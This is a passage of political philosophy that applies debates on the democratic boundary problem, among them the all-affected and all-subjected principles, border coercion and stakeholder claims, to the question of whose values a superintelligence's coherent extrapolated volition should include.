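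Tännsjö avoids the problem by denying that our political decisions affect distant future people at all. He relies on an observation by the philosophers Thomas Schwartz and Derek Parfit. A major economic policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so different children are born, and they later have different children of their own. Parfit thought that after three centuries, nobody in the community would have been born if we had chosen a different policy. Those people cannot say that another policy would have been better for them, because they would not have existed under it. The people who would have existed instead are not affected either, because they never exist.

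Here is how this works with three options. The third kills everyone this month, and the numbers again measure how well each person does.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alive today | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| A child conceived next year | 10 | 4 | never exists |
| P, born in 300 years | 10 | never exists | never exists |
| Q, born in 300 years | never exists | 4 | never exists |

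The living person has 10 units at stake. P and Q each exist under only one option, so we can't compare how they fare under different options, and the stakes reading leaves them out. The child is harder to classify. Tännsjö calls people *necessary* if they will exist whatever we decide, and he accepts that we can affect them. The child is not necessary, because option 3 prevents her birth, yet she would clearly be better off under option 1 than under option 2. If one option is extinction, no future person is necessary. It seems better to compare only the options under which a person exists, which gives the child a stake of 6.

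The possibilist reading also includes P and Q. It covers every decision anyone could ever make, not just these three options, and some of those decisions would leave P in existence but better or worse off. Goodin says that our actions certainly affect the interests of future generations. He considers appointing guardians for them, as courts do for young heirs, but doubts that anyone could care enough about people so remote. He calculates that if everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, each of us will have 256 descendants living in 300 years. The figure should be 1,024, which strengthens his point. He concludes that democracies must protect future people through public policy, and that a majority that refuses to do so is being undemocratic.

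*Democratically Binding* does not address Parfit's observation. Tännsjö does reply to people who share Goodin's intuition, who had told him that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will have a common interest in our disposing of nuclear waste safely. He answers that if careless disposal is part of the history that produced them, and their lives are worth living, they have reason to be glad of it. He still believes the carelessness would be wrong, even though it would wrong no one. Adding up the interests of those affected cannot, alone, reveal a wrong of that kind, so living voters have to recognize it by asking what is morally right.

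Tännsjö's argument removes one objection to the principle, which is that it requires people to participate when they cannot. It doesn't show that we may ignore the distant future, or that we cannot affect our children and grandchildren. The argument also has an awkward result for people whose lives would be so bad that they would rather not have been born. Tännsjö agrees that they would protest, but he finds it hard to say that we would have affected them, since no other choice would have given them a better life.

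An AI weakens the premise that future people cannot take part. Lagerspetz excludes them from the all-affected principle because they are not agents in our world. He contrasts that principle with one from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, under which a norm is valid only if everyone affected *could* accept it in a rational discussion. Habermas's test doesn't require anyone to be present. CEV also relies on what people would want under hypothetical conditions, and a superintelligence might be able to model P and Q as well as it models the living.

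It would then face a puzzle that Tännsjö raises about political representatives for the unborn. Policy A leads to 10 billion very happy people, and policy B leads to 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If we represent only the people who will actually exist, they will approve of whichever policy we choose. An AI that consulted them could do almost anything and still have their approval, provided it created people who were glad to be alive.

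Representing everyone who might exist seems no better, because the 11 billion outvote the 10 billion. Tännsjö considers weighting each person's vote by what they have at stake, counting nonexistence as zero. If a very happy life is worth 100 and a barely good one is worth 1, the 10 billion very happy people win by 1,000 billion units to 11 billion. But they would lose to 1,001 billion people with lives barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it but expects that many people would not, and he thinks the whole exercise is too fanciful to be a model of democracy.

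Restricting the base to people alive when the AI starts avoids the puzzle, but Tännsjö's argument does not justify making that restriction permanent. His argument concerns the remote effects of decisions that governments make now, whereas a superintelligence might still be making decisions in 300 years. Once P has been born, the AI's next choice could make her life better or worse. She would then have as much at stake as anyone alive today, but a base that never changed would exclude her.

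## Should everyone subject to a power have a say in how it is used?

P has a stake in what the AI does, but she could also object that it rules her though she has no say in it, however well it treats her. The all-subjected principle is based on this objection.

Lagerspetz finds the principle in a remark by Olympe de Gouges, an early feminist who declared during the French Revolution that if women had a right to enter the scaffold, they should also have a right to enter the legislature. It was enough for her argument that the state could judge and punish women under laws they had no part in making. She did not need to show that the criminal law made women worse off. A law against murder might benefit them greatly, and a woman who never broke the law would have no reason to fear the scaffold.

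Goodin and Arrhenius, in a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman (2022), connect the principle to an idea in Rousseau and Kant, that autonomous people must give laws to themselves. In a self-governing people, those who make the rules are the same people who have to follow them. The chapter's version gives a vote on a law to all and only the people who *would* be subject to it if it passed. Nobody is subject to a law before it exists, so if only people already subject to it could vote, nobody could vote on a new law.

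### Legal duties and force

Being subject to a law could mean that you have a duty under it or that officials may use force against you. In Bowman's volume, the political theorist Ludvig Beckman gives examples of each without the other. A highway robber coerces his victims, but his orders are not laws. Members of parliament have a legal duty to follow the rules of procedure, but they are not usually prosecuted for breaking them. Enforcement can also stop while the duty remains. In 2012 the Obama administration announced that it would not prosecute or expel certain people who had entered the United States illegally as children. Goodin and Arrhenius point out that these people were still subject to immigration law.

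Arrhenius reports that in 2014 Beckman proposed requiring both conditions, so that a person is subject to a state only if she has duties under its laws and its coercive institutions can enforce those duties. This excludes the robber's victims and anyone a state claims to bind but cannot coerce.

In his chapter for Bowman's volume, however, Beckman argues that law need not be coercive. A system of rules counts as law if it includes rules for changing the rules and some body has the authority to determine what the rules are. Sports clubs, companies and perhaps even pirates have such systems. If the all-subjected principle applies to law in this sense, a company's employees have a presumptive claim to take part in making its rules, whether or not anyone could force them to comply. The 2014 proposal would apply the principle mainly to the state, while the later view extends it to most organizations.

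### Do borders coerce the people outside them?

The best-known application of the principle concerns people a state keeps out. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) starts from Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, on which an autonomous person needs certain mental capacities, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from the will of others. Abizadeh argues that coercion always invades a person's independence, even when it leaves her capacities intact and leaves her plenty of options.

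He concludes from this that a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and that in a democracy this means letting them take part in deciding how the state uses it. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, because guards hold people back by force and the state threatens to punish those who cross anyway. Foreigners therefore have a claim to a say in a state's border controls.

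The argument concerns who controls a border and leaves open how strict the controls should be, so citizens and foreigners who decided together might still choose to close it. Abizadeh's example of joint control is the existing border between Ontario and Manitoba, where the two provinces determine entry policy together through Canada's federal institutions. He adds that the all-affected principle would make his case easier, but he does not need it.

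David Miller's reply, *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), distinguishes coercion from prevention. He argues that border controls may restrict people's freedom, but prevention need not undermine their autonomy, so it does not entitle them to a democratic say. Mendoza explains the distinction in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (2020) by saying that a state that keeps people out stops them from doing one very specific thing and leaves their other options open.

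In one of Miller's examples, Jane tells Peter that she won't go with him if he chooses a particular Thai restaurant. He can still choose any other, and she has not coerced him. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers by changing the threat. If Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going to that restaurant, he has as many other restaurants as before, but she is clearly coercing him. The law against murder also forbids one thing and leaves many others open. Abizadeh objects that if preventive laws need no democratic justification, then much of the criminal law needs none.

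Miller also imagines a Scottish landowner who threatens to have anyone shot who sets foot on his remote island. Hardly anyone wants to go there, so it may seem odd to say that he coerces us all. Abizadeh compares us to a happy servant whose master gives her a good range of options. She has no wish to leave her master's protection, but she is not independent, because the master would beat her if she tried.

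These examples make it hard to deny that an armed border coerces people, but they don't show that everyone it coerces should have a vote. Miller could reply that residents get a vote on the murder law because they live under a whole legal system, while a foreigner at the border faces a single prohibition. In 2009 he suggested that outsiders would have a claim if a state subjected them to its laws, "or a significant portion of them". Goodin and Arrhenius doubt that anyone can measure this portion by counting laws. A legislature can impose the same duties through one long statute or ten short ones, and a handful of laws might govern most of what a person wants to do. To decide which laws matter most, we would have to ask how much they affect people, which the all-subjected principle was supposed to avoid.

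Miller does accept that prevention invades autonomy if it leaves someone without an adequate range of options. Someone fleeing persecution with nowhere else to go might therefore have a claim even on his account. *Dangerous Daydreams* (Blog of the APA, 2024) objects that theorists like Miller imagine border controls without asking how states will impose them. It cites the US policy, introduced in 2018, of forcibly taking migrant children from the adults they were traveling with. That policy did far more than close off one option. But a state could meet this objection by enforcing its border more gently, whereas Abizadeh's objection applies to any border that a state is prepared to defend by force.

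### How many people are subject to a law?

Arrhenius thinks the principle would give votes to many more people than now have them, although part of its appeal is that it seems to give them to roughly the same people. He says that the Swedish law on seat belts binds him even if he never travels by car, because he could be prosecuted if he ever rode in one without a seat belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone in the world, since anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted too.

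Whether this follows depends on how we read the conditions in a law. Goodin and Arrhenius distinguish two readings, where *x* is a person, *y* is a condition such as driving in Sweden, and *O* is the obligation:

- narrow scope: for all *x*, if *y* is true of *x*, then *x* has obligation *O*;
- wide scope: every *x* has the obligation to do *O* if *y*.

On the wide reading, someone in Australia already has a duty to wear a seat belt if she drives in Sweden, and she complies by staying at home. A mixed reading treats the territorial condition as narrow and the driving condition as wide, so she has a duty to wear a seat belt if she drives only once she is in Sweden.

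| Reading of the seat-belt law | Who is subject to it |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Drivers in Sweden |
| Wide scope | Everyone in the world |
| Mixed scope | Everyone in Sweden |

The mixed reading comes closest to an ordinary electorate. But if theorists choose it for that reason, they can't then cite the match with existing practice as evidence for the principle. The narrow reading has a different problem: it would let only polluters vote on a law against pollution, excluding the people who drink the water. It would also have given only foreigners a vote on Britain's requirement that resident foreigners register with the police.

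The argument from hypothetical liability is weakest for people who would have to travel to become liable. Goodin and Arrhenius themselves compare these people to someone who builds a house next to a factory and then complains about the fumes. Tort law gives him no claim to compensation, because he knew about the hazard and could have built elsewhere. Someone who has never been to South Africa can similarly avoid its laws by not going. But a 17-year-old American man will have to register for the draft at 18 even if he does nothing to bring this about. We could say he is already subject to the draft law, or nearly so, without saying the same of everyone who might one day move to the United States.

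This reply does not help with laws meant to bind people where they already are. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. If having a duty under a law is enough to entitle someone to a vote on it, everyone in the world should have a vote on this Act. This result is still less sweeping than Goodin's possibilist reading, since it covers only laws meant to apply worldwide.

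### Is subjection a way of being affected?

Arrhenius suggests that the two principles need not compete. Utilitarians share one principle even though they disagree about whether well-being consists in pleasure or in satisfied preferences. Similarly, he thinks the all-affected principle could count subjection to law as one kind of effect, alongside effects on people's well-being. De Gouges and the Danes living across from Barsebäck would then both have a claim under that principle.

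Goodin objected to Arrhenius that a law nobody enforces, or could enforce, may still bind people, though it seems odd to say that it affects them. Arrhenius guesses that such a law should not give anyone a say. Lagerspetz similarly notes that every Finnish law affects his own legal position in a "tautological sense", but he owns so little that he can neither obey nor disobey many of them. If only effects on people's lives count, the principle no longer captures part of de Gouges's complaint, which does not depend on whether a law changes what any particular woman does. To capture it, Arrhenius would have to treat living under someone else's rule as a stake in itself.

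The philosopher Vuko Andrić, also writing in Bowman's volume, prefers to keep the principles apart. He takes the concept of democracy to involve a group governing itself. If group A governs group B, this is self-government only if A and B have exactly the same members. Democratic decisions also give every member of A an equal right to participate. It follows that a person should take part in a decision if and only if she belongs to B, the group it governs. Andrić says that governing people means binding or coercing them, not merely affecting them.

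A defender of the all-affected principle could make the same argument with "determining a group's affairs" in place of "governing" it, so Andrić tests the two ideals on cases. In one, a state votes to wage war on a smaller neighbor whose citizens have no vote. He concludes that their exclusion is not what makes the decision wrong, because the war would still seem wrong if they could vote and the larger population outvoted them.

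The conclusion is too strong. The original decision could have been wrong both because it was a war of aggression and because it excluded the victims, and giving them votes would remove only the second fault. Andrić's test also gives everyone one vote, whereas Arrhenius would distribute influence according to what people have at stake, and might give a veto to people whose lives depended on the result. The neighbor's citizens could then stop the war, so Arrhenius's version of the principle passes the test, though a version with equal votes does not explain what is wrong with the war.

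### What would it mean for an AI to rule us?

Andrić does not settle whether being subject to a power means being coerced by it, having legal duties under it, or something else. The answer makes a large difference if that power is a superintelligence. These writers do not discuss rule by an AI, so applying their accounts to it is an inference.

Suppose people are subject to a ruler only if its commands give them duties. If a superintelligence issued rules, everyone they addressed would then have a claim to a say. But a CEV-based AI might cure diseases, move money and dismantle weapons without telling anyone to do anything. On this account nobody would be subject to it, and its builders could leave anyone out of the extrapolation base without violating the principle. That can't be right, since the AI would have more power over people's lives than any legislature. The account also gives no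 claim to those who cannot have duties. The English writer William Cobbett argued in 1830 that the insane should have no vote because "the law demands no duty at their hands". The same argument would exclude the very young children whom Arbital's default base includes.

Coercion is a better test of who should have a say. Suppose the superintelligence uses force against anyone who tries to build a rival to it. Most people will never try, but they could still be subject to its power, just as a happy servant who never tries to leave is still subject to a master's. Abizadeh holds that people are subject to coercion when a state's agents stand ready to use force against them, even if the directive to do so is secret. If that applies to an AI, this policy would give nearly everyone a claim to a say. Miller could reply that the policy gives nobody such a claim, because it prevents one specific act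 and leaves the rest of life open.

People could also count as subject to any power that can interfere with them at will and does not have to answer to them. Abizadeh notes that his condition of independence resembles the ideal of non-domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defends. On Abizadeh's account, the capacity to interfere is not coercive unless someone also authorizes force or threatens to use it. But a superintelligence's capacity seems to be the most worrying thing about it. If capacity were enough, everyone alive would be subject to a superintelligence as soon as it was powerful enough, even if it never gave an order or used force. The principle would no longer be modest, however. A state with long-range nuclear missiles can kill people almost anywhere, so all those people would have a claim to a say in how it uses the missiles.

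Adding someone to the extrapolation base might not satisfy a claim based on subjection. Abizadeh contrasts liberal justification, which asks whether a law is justifiable to each person as free and equal, with democratic justification, which requires people actually to take part. An enlightened autocrat's laws could pass the liberal test and fail the democratic one, and so could the actions of an AI that worked out what everyone would want. Giving a person's volition a weight might be enough if her claim rests on her stakes, but if it rests on subjection, she can reply that the AI still rules her and that she has no control over it.

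The accounts differ more when the AI's power is limited. Suppose an AI governs Sweden and can do nothing elsewhere.

| What subjection consists in | Superintelligence with worldwide power | AI whose power stops at Sweden's borders |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under its commands | Everyone its rules address, or nobody if it issues none | People in Sweden whom its rules address |
| Coercion | Everyone it forces, threatens or stands ready to use force against | People it coerces in Sweden, and foreigners it keeps out |
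| Unaccountable capacity to interfere | Everyone alive | People in Sweden or at its border |

Tourists and would-be immigrants are the difficult cases for the Swedish AI. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a reply to Abizadeh, argues that state coercion requires democratic legitimation only for those subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. That would exclude most tourists, who chose to come and can go home, and probably many people at the border, who can go elsewhere. The same restriction would exclude nobody under a worldwide superintelligence, because people could not move outside its power.

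People in Copenhagen are a harder case. If the Swedish AI ran the Barsebäck nuclear plant, they would have a stake in its decisions, although it would neither command nor coerce them. But if it could deliberately cause an accident, it would have the capacity to interfere with them, and its power would extend across the border. An instruction to leave Danes alone would not change this if the AI could disregard it.

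## Should membership be worldwide, or stop at states or stakeholders?

People in Copenhagen are a hard case because power and its effects can both cross borders. Some theorists conclude that the demos should include everyone in the world. Others would limit it to a single state, and others would include anyone with a lasting stake in a community, wherever they live.

### From the boundary problem to a world demos

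Goodin arrives at a worldwide demos by counting everyone a decision could possibly affect, and Abizadeh by counting everyone whom borders coerce. Hans Agné, starting from the regress, argued in 2010 that the founding of a people is democratic only if all of humanity takes part in setting its boundaries. In *Why the Demos Should Be Bounded by the State* (2012), the political theorist Sarah Song writes that Agné would have a global authority settle disputed boundaries and would allow outsiders to intervene in states with undemocratic constitutions. David Held, who defends "cosmopolitan democracy", expects the nation-state to wither away in time, with states surviving only as parts of a system of global democratic law.

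All of these writers argue from a puzzle about membership to a case for new global institutions. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* objects that the conclusion does not follow, and calls the boundary problem an "analytical distraction" in thinking about global reform. The article does not oppose such reform. It allows that one can believe poor and oppressed people have a very strong claim to live in the countries they want to enter. But that claim rests on their needs, and would be just as strong if nobody had noticed a boundary problem.

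The article treats Goodin's argument similarly. If we value democracy because it promotes people's interests, we have to ask whose interests matter. Goodin answers that everyone's do, because he thinks morality is impartial. He has argued elsewhere that even our special duties to fellow citizens get all their moral force from our duties to people in general. Someone who believes this has reason to care about foreigners before asking who should vote, and might find that something other than votes would help foreigners more.

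The article uses a *reductio* against Abizadeh. Democratic laws have a special authority because a person who disobeys them fails to respect the others who had an equal say. A state with official racial segregation forfeits that authority, and not only for its segregation laws. If excluding foreigners from decisions on border controls also denies them equal standing, every state that excludes them has forfeited its authority too, and its citizens no longer have a general duty to obey the law, even on matters unrelated to borders.

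Abizadeh could reply that a state might lose its authority over entry but keep its authority over taxation. The article answers that this authority comes from treating people as equals, so it belongs to the legal system as a whole. That seems too strict, since a legal system can treat people as equals to a greater or lesser degree, and its authority might vary accordingly.

The wider objection doesn't depend on the *reductio*, and it also applies to an extrapolation base. The regress gives no reason to include everyone, so a worldwide base needs some other justification, such as what a superintelligence could do to each of us.

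### Song's case for the state

Song thinks Whelan was right that democracy cannot define its own people if it is only a procedure. Schumpeter, who saw democracy as only a procedure, concluded that every people must be left to define itself, even if it excludes some people because of their race or sex. Dahl replied that on this view Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. His reply makes sense only if democracy has values of its own. Song therefore asks why anyone should want democracy, and uses the answer to decide who belongs to the demos.

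Song's answer is political equality, which she calls a *constitutive* condition of democracy, meaning that it is part of what democracy is. It requires equal rights to vote, speak and assemble. Because she favors a deliberative conception of democracy, in which citizens owe one another reasons they could accept, she adds freedom of religion and of nonpolitical speech. People also need equal opportunities to use their rights, and these opportunities are unequal when some people have less money, information or motivation to take part than others.

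Solidarity is an *instrumental* condition, meaning that it helps bring about political equality. People have solidarity in Song's sense if they give one another's interests some weight for their own sake. This makes deliberation easier, because people are more willing to give up a position today if they expect others to do the same for them later. It also makes better-off people willing to pay for food stamps, medical care and housing for others, who are then better able to take part in politics.

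Song argues that the all-affected principle and the coercion version of the all-subjected principle make both conditions harder to meet. One difficulty is size. Rousseau thought that the social bond weakens as a state grows, and in a demos of billions each person has little reason to learn about an issue or vote on it. Studies of voter turnout find the highest rates in small countries such as Malta. But a statistical analysis by Andrew Rose found that larger countries score higher on Polity IV, an index of democracy. Song replies that the index largely ignores who can vote, since it rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, long before Swiss women could vote.

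That is a good reason to distrust the index, but the turnout studies do not support limiting membership to a state either. The main difference they find is between very small countries and all the rest, which is little evidence about whether a demos of more than a billion Indians works better than one of eight billion people.

The other difficulty is that the demos would change with every decision, an objection Song takes from Whelan and raises against both principles. She expects people would then spend most of their political energy arguing about who should have a say. A group that exists for only one decision also has little chance to develop the solidarity that would lead its members to share resources. Giving people influence in proportion to their stakes would not keep the demos small, and it could give Latin Americans more say than US citizens over some US trade decisions.

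The state avoids these difficulties, and Song gives three reasons for making it the boundary:

- **Rights.** Without a common legal system, people disagree about what rights they have, and some violate rights that everyone accepts. The state defines rights, enforces them and settles disputes about them.
- **Solidarity.** Citizens who share stable institutions and a political culture are more likely to trust one another, and so to take part, than people who meet for a single decision.
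- **Representation.** Representatives in a state know in advance whom they answer to.

She grants that it is an accident of history that states came to do these things, but thinks it matters morally that they do.

A world state could also define rights and have a stable membership. Song considers Alexander Wendt's decentralized version, with national armies and a good deal of local autonomy, but rejects it. Kant feared that a single world power would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, and Song adds that corruption would do more harm in a state with more means of coercion. Such a state might also make the world's cultures more uniform. Each person's voice would be weaker than in any existing country, and a world state that failed to be democratic might help the strongest country project its power and relabel its violence as police work.

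Song still suggests ways to protect outsiders and give them a say. States could sign treaties that limit the harm they do to one another. Two countries could exchange seats in their legislatures. British members could then speak, and perhaps vote, in the French National Assembly, for example. David Miller would let foreign representatives speak but not vote. Randomly chosen Americans and Mexicans could meet to discuss migration and recommend policies. Song admits that powerful states might treat some of these arrangements as token gestures.

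Song's argument supports a stable demos the size of a state, but it doesn't determine which state. Either the United Kingdom or a united Ireland could secure rights in Northern Ireland and give representatives a definite constituency. Elsewhere, solidarity might be a reason to choose one state over another, but people in Northern Ireland disagree about which of the two they feel solidarity with. Song accepts that there may be good reasons to move a border, such as correcting a historical injustice, but those reasons would have to come from outside her theory.

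### Stakeholders who live elsewhere

People can leave a state and still depend on what becomes of it. Rainer Bauböck's *stakeholder principle* gives people a say in a community if their autonomy and well-being depend on that community governing itself and flourishing. A single effect is not enough, so the farmer in Malawi who might gain from a town's road budget does not qualify, because her life prospects do not depend on the town's. Bauböck uses the principle to defend, with qualifications, voting by citizens who live abroad.

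Ashwini Vasanthakumar extends it to exiles, whether or not they are still citizens, in her chapter of Bowman's volume. Her main example is the Tamils who fled Sri Lanka during the civil war of 1983 to 2009, in which the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam fought for an independent state. Nearly a million Sri Lankan Tamils have settled abroad since the war began. Many of them lobbied foreign governments and sent money to the Tigers, who extorted some of it. The Tigers murdered Tamil dissidents, recruited children and drove Muslims out of the territory they held. Critics say that such diasporas prolong wars while other people suffer the consequences.

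Vasanthakumar thinks exiles are entitled to a say, but not always an equal one. She distinguishes three kinds of stake:

- a *basic* interest in having secure political membership somewhere, which refugees in camps lack;
- a *property* interest in a house, farm or business they left behind;
- an *identitarian* interest in the future of a community that is part of who they are.

How much say each group should have depends on which of these interests a decision puts at stake, as her two main examples show.

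| | Terms for ending the war | How to remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamils living in the north and east of Sri Lanka | The most say | An equal say |
| Tamil refugees in India with insecure status | About the same as residents | An equal say |
| Tamils settled in North America, Europe or Australia | Some say, but the least | An equal say |

The Tamil Youth Organisation in Britain claimed in 2010 that all Tamils were equal in the struggle, wherever they were born or held citizenship. Vasanthakumar considers three arguments for that view. The first is that exiles have suffered and made sacrifices, but this entitles them to recognition and redress, not to extra power over people who still live with the danger. The second is that it seems wrong to let a state silence people by expelling them. She answers that the state should restore their right to live there, and that a smaller say is not the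 same as silence. The third is that exiles may be better at defending long-term goals because they are not desperate for peace. She sees a danger in that, because while exiles hold out, the people still living there bear the consequences, such as children being unable to go to school.

Claudio López-Guerra doubts that feelings should count at all. He argues that a humane person might be ill with distress about wars all over the world, and it would be absurd to give her a vote in every country. Vasanthakumar replies that exiles have more than feelings, because their own well-being depends on what happens to the community. She contrasts them with an imaginary Canadian who has learned Swedish, follows the news from Sweden and may understand its politics very well, but has no ties to the country and therefore no stake in its politics.

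This is a plausible way to tell stakeholders from sympathizers, but we need to know which community is relevant. In the example of a peace settlement, Vasanthakumar ranks the claims of different groups of Tamils, but the Sinhalese majority also has a lasting stake in whether the island becomes two countries. They should have a say if the relevant community is Sri Lanka, but perhaps not if it is the Tamils of the north and east. The war was partly about which of these communities should govern itself, and people on both sides had a stake in the community they wanted.

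### Do Song's reasons apply to an AI?

Song does not discuss AI, so applying her reasons to an extrapolation base is an inference. CEV would remove much of what makes a large demos unworkable. People would not need the motivation to turn out and vote, and they would not have to study trade policy, because the AI would work out what each person would want if she knew more. In a base of eight billion, a person's share of the total weight would be tiny but equal to everyone else's, and she would not need more money or free time to make it count.

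The practical side of the stability problem is also less serious for an AI. A superintelligence affects everyone, so its base would not have to change from one decision to the next. If an AI with a narrower task needed a different base for each decision, it could list the members without months of argument, though people might still dispute what it had counted as a stake.

As Song argues, people would still need freedom of religion and speech, and something to enforce them, but a superintelligence could do this worldwide, so the need no longer favors the state. Whether the AI *would* do it is less certain. Under CEV, it would protect a small religion if people's extrapolated volitions supported this, or if they objected to persecution strongly enough to block it. Song regards religious liberty as part of democracy itself, so she could not accept protection that depended on what most people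 turned out to want.

Solidarity matters because it helps people bargain patiently and because it leads them to care about one another. Only the second reason applies here, since people wouldn't bargain. The AI would act on their wishes, and if the base were full of people indifferent to some minority, it might neglect that minority. Yudkowsky's wording seems to supply some of the missing solidarity. The AI is supposed to work out what we would want if we had "grown up farther together", which amounts to imagining the shared history that Song thinks only institutions like the state can provide.

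But the answer could depend on whom the AI imagines growing up together. If the base contained only Swedes, the AI might imagine them growing closer to one another while their attitude to Danes stayed the same. Song has reason to prefer a group that already has some solidarity when the group elects a government. But an AI that can extrapolate a shared history could do so for everyone, and leaving people out might make those included care less about them.

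Song's third reason is that representatives must know whom they represent and answer to those people. Any fixed base, whether of ten million people or eight billion, would give the AI a definite list of the people it represents. Voters can remove a representative who neglects them, but the people in a base might have no way to remove the AI, and making the base smaller would not give them one.

Carol Gould raises a related objection in *Taming Economic Power*, part of a volume edited by Fung and Gray (2024). She thinks equal membership belongs to groups whose members pursue shared goals together, such as a state or a firm, and that each person's contribution to a worldwide demos would be tiny. But she also thinks that when a decision seriously threatens outsiders' basic human rights, the people making it must hear from them, not just imagine how it will affect them. Gould is writing about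 corporations and global institutions, whose managers may imagine those effects badly, while a superintelligence might imagine them very well. Her objection would still apply to a superintelligence if people are entitled to speak for themselves even to someone who already knows what they will say.

The part of Song's case that applies best to a superintelligence is Kant's fear of a world despotism. A superintelligence could have more means of coercion than any world state, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. This is a reason not to give one system so much power, but it doesn't favor a smaller base. In another chapter of Bowman's volume, Miller distinguishes a democracy's *domain*, which is where and to whom its decisions apply, from its *constituency*, the people who take part in them. He says the two should ideally match. A state comes close, which is part of why Song's answer is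 attractive. But Song's argument doesn't support a government building a superintelligence to serve only its own citizens, because the domain would then be the whole world and the constituency a single country.

The stakeholder principle also leads to a worldwide base for a superintelligence, since everyone's future would depend on how the system developed. The principle would make more difference for an AI that governed only Sweden. That AI's base would include Swedes who had fled abroad and hoped to return, but not the Canadian enthusiast. Vasanthakumar's graded say would also give people different weights for different decisions, whereas Arbital proposes equal weights throughout.

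### Extrapolating a chosen few

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a base chosen by merit. The AI would begin by extrapolating the values of a small group of distinguished people, though its actions would affect everyone. The post suggests winners of Nobel Prizes other than the peace prize, partly because many people would think of that group unprompted, which would make it seem less arbitrary than most. The AI might later replace this base with one that included all of humanity.

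Some of the post's reasons are practical. It assumes that programmers would need detailed recordings of people's brains before switching the AI on. Scanning seven billion people might be impossible even after scanning one had become routine, and some people would refuse. If the AI then concluded that humanity wanted it to shut down, the programmers might have disrupted the world's economy and politics for nothing.

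The post also argues that extrapolating laureates would probably give a better result. Yudkowsky had conceded that most of humanity might not turn out to be kind when extrapolated, and the post argues that people who have dedicated their lives to science are more likely to. Programmers might also misspecify what it means to "know more", so it would be safer to start with people who needed less improvement. Finally, similar people have fewer conflicting goals, so the AI would be more likely to find something they agreed on. The post concludes that if extrapolating everyone is much harder to do well, a good extrapolation of a few people might be closer to what humanity wants than a poor extrapolation of everyone.

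The post gives little weight to the complaint that choosing the laureates disenfranchises people, calling this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the joy and suffering at stake. Yudkowsky had asked whether we would want programmers from al-Qaeda to pick the people *they* considered wise and kind. The post argues that we would not, but that we can use our own judgment, and it judges al-Qaeda's choice to be worse than humanity as a whole and the laureates to be better.

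One commenter pointed out that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which CEV already corrects for, and that there is little reason to expect great scientists to be especially good people. Another suggested a lottery, which would meet most of the practical concerns without favoring anyone. How well it represented small groups would depend on the sample size. A group of about eight million people, or one in a thousand of humanity, has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. In a sample of 10,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. A tribe of a hundred people would almost certainly be missing from both, though each member would have the same chance of selection as anyone else.

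The commenter who proposed the lottery also worried that an AI built on laureates might be hostile to the people it left out. The post's author replied that including someone protects her only if the AI is very sensitive to individual objections, and an AI that sensitive might never do anything. The reply is fair when one person is left out, but a base of laureates leaves out nearly everyone, and an AI might have to take account of a billion objections even if it could safely ignore one.

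Another reply compared choosing a favorite group to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. If several teams are trying to build a superintelligence and think alike, a team that favors its own choice of people should expect the others to do the same. The author accepted this as an argument for including everyone, and agreed that it would become important if rival projects were likely when the AI was nearly finished. Several companies are now competing to build such systems, so rival projects at that stage seem likely.

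Some commenters wanted to include all of humanity except the worst people. One would have left out psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and "jerks in general". Another answered that "your 'jerk' may be my best mate" and argued that nobody needed to identify such people, since they were a small minority and the majority would prevail. The first commenter called this a hope, because nobody had specified how CEV would combine volitions. He added that excluded people would not necessarily be neglected, since those included might care about them.

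Miller makes a similar distinction about the all-affected principle. A hiring committee should consider every applicant's interests without giving applicants a seat on the committee. The comparison is weaker for an extrapolation base, because a rejected applicant can look for another job, and laws limit what the committee may do to her. Someone outside a superintelligence's extrapolation base would depend entirely on the goodwill of the people in it.

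Another proposal would avoid choosing a single base for everyone by having an AI create several alternative societies. People could join one or stay as they were, so no group would impose its values on the unwilling. Each society's domain would then match its constituency, as Miller recommends, at least for adults who had chosen to join. But something would have to stop the societies from attacking one another. If an AI did this, it would need power over all of them, and its builders would still have to decide whose volitions should guide it.

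## Can we simply accept the boundaries that history has left?

The builders of an AI could give up looking for a principle and use an existing boundary. Most democracies did something like this. Wars, treaties and royal marriages set many borders long before the people inside them could vote, and elections were later held within those same borders. As Song observes, democratic theorists have mostly taken the resulting peoples for granted. Some thought of them as nations that existed before politics, and others assumed a territorial state.

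### Must every people define itself?

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter argued that a democrat has to accept each society's own decision about who counts as its people. "Must we not leave it to every populus to define himself?" he asked. He pointed out that every country denies the vote to young children because it thinks them unfit to use it, and that the same reason applies to an indefinite number of adults. Fitness is a matter of opinion and degree, so each society needs rules for deciding who has it. One society may judge it by whether people can support themselves. A devout society may think religious dissenters unfit, and others may think the same of women or of a particular race. Schumpeter thought that an outsider who rejects these beliefs should criticize them rather than call the society undemocratic.

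Schumpeter accepted the consequences of this view. In one footnote he mentioned that southern American states often denied black people the vote and that Germany excluded Jews from citizenship. In another he wrote that a Bolshevik sees anyone outside the party the way a zealot sees a heretic, so the party's rule would not in itself make the Soviet Union undemocratic. He considered the country undemocratic only because the party ran its own affairs undemocratically.

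Robert Dahl found Schumpeter's view absurd. It implies that the American South could have been a democracy while excluding its black population from the demos. Dahl replied that, to the extent of this exclusion, the South was "undemocratic in relation to its black population".

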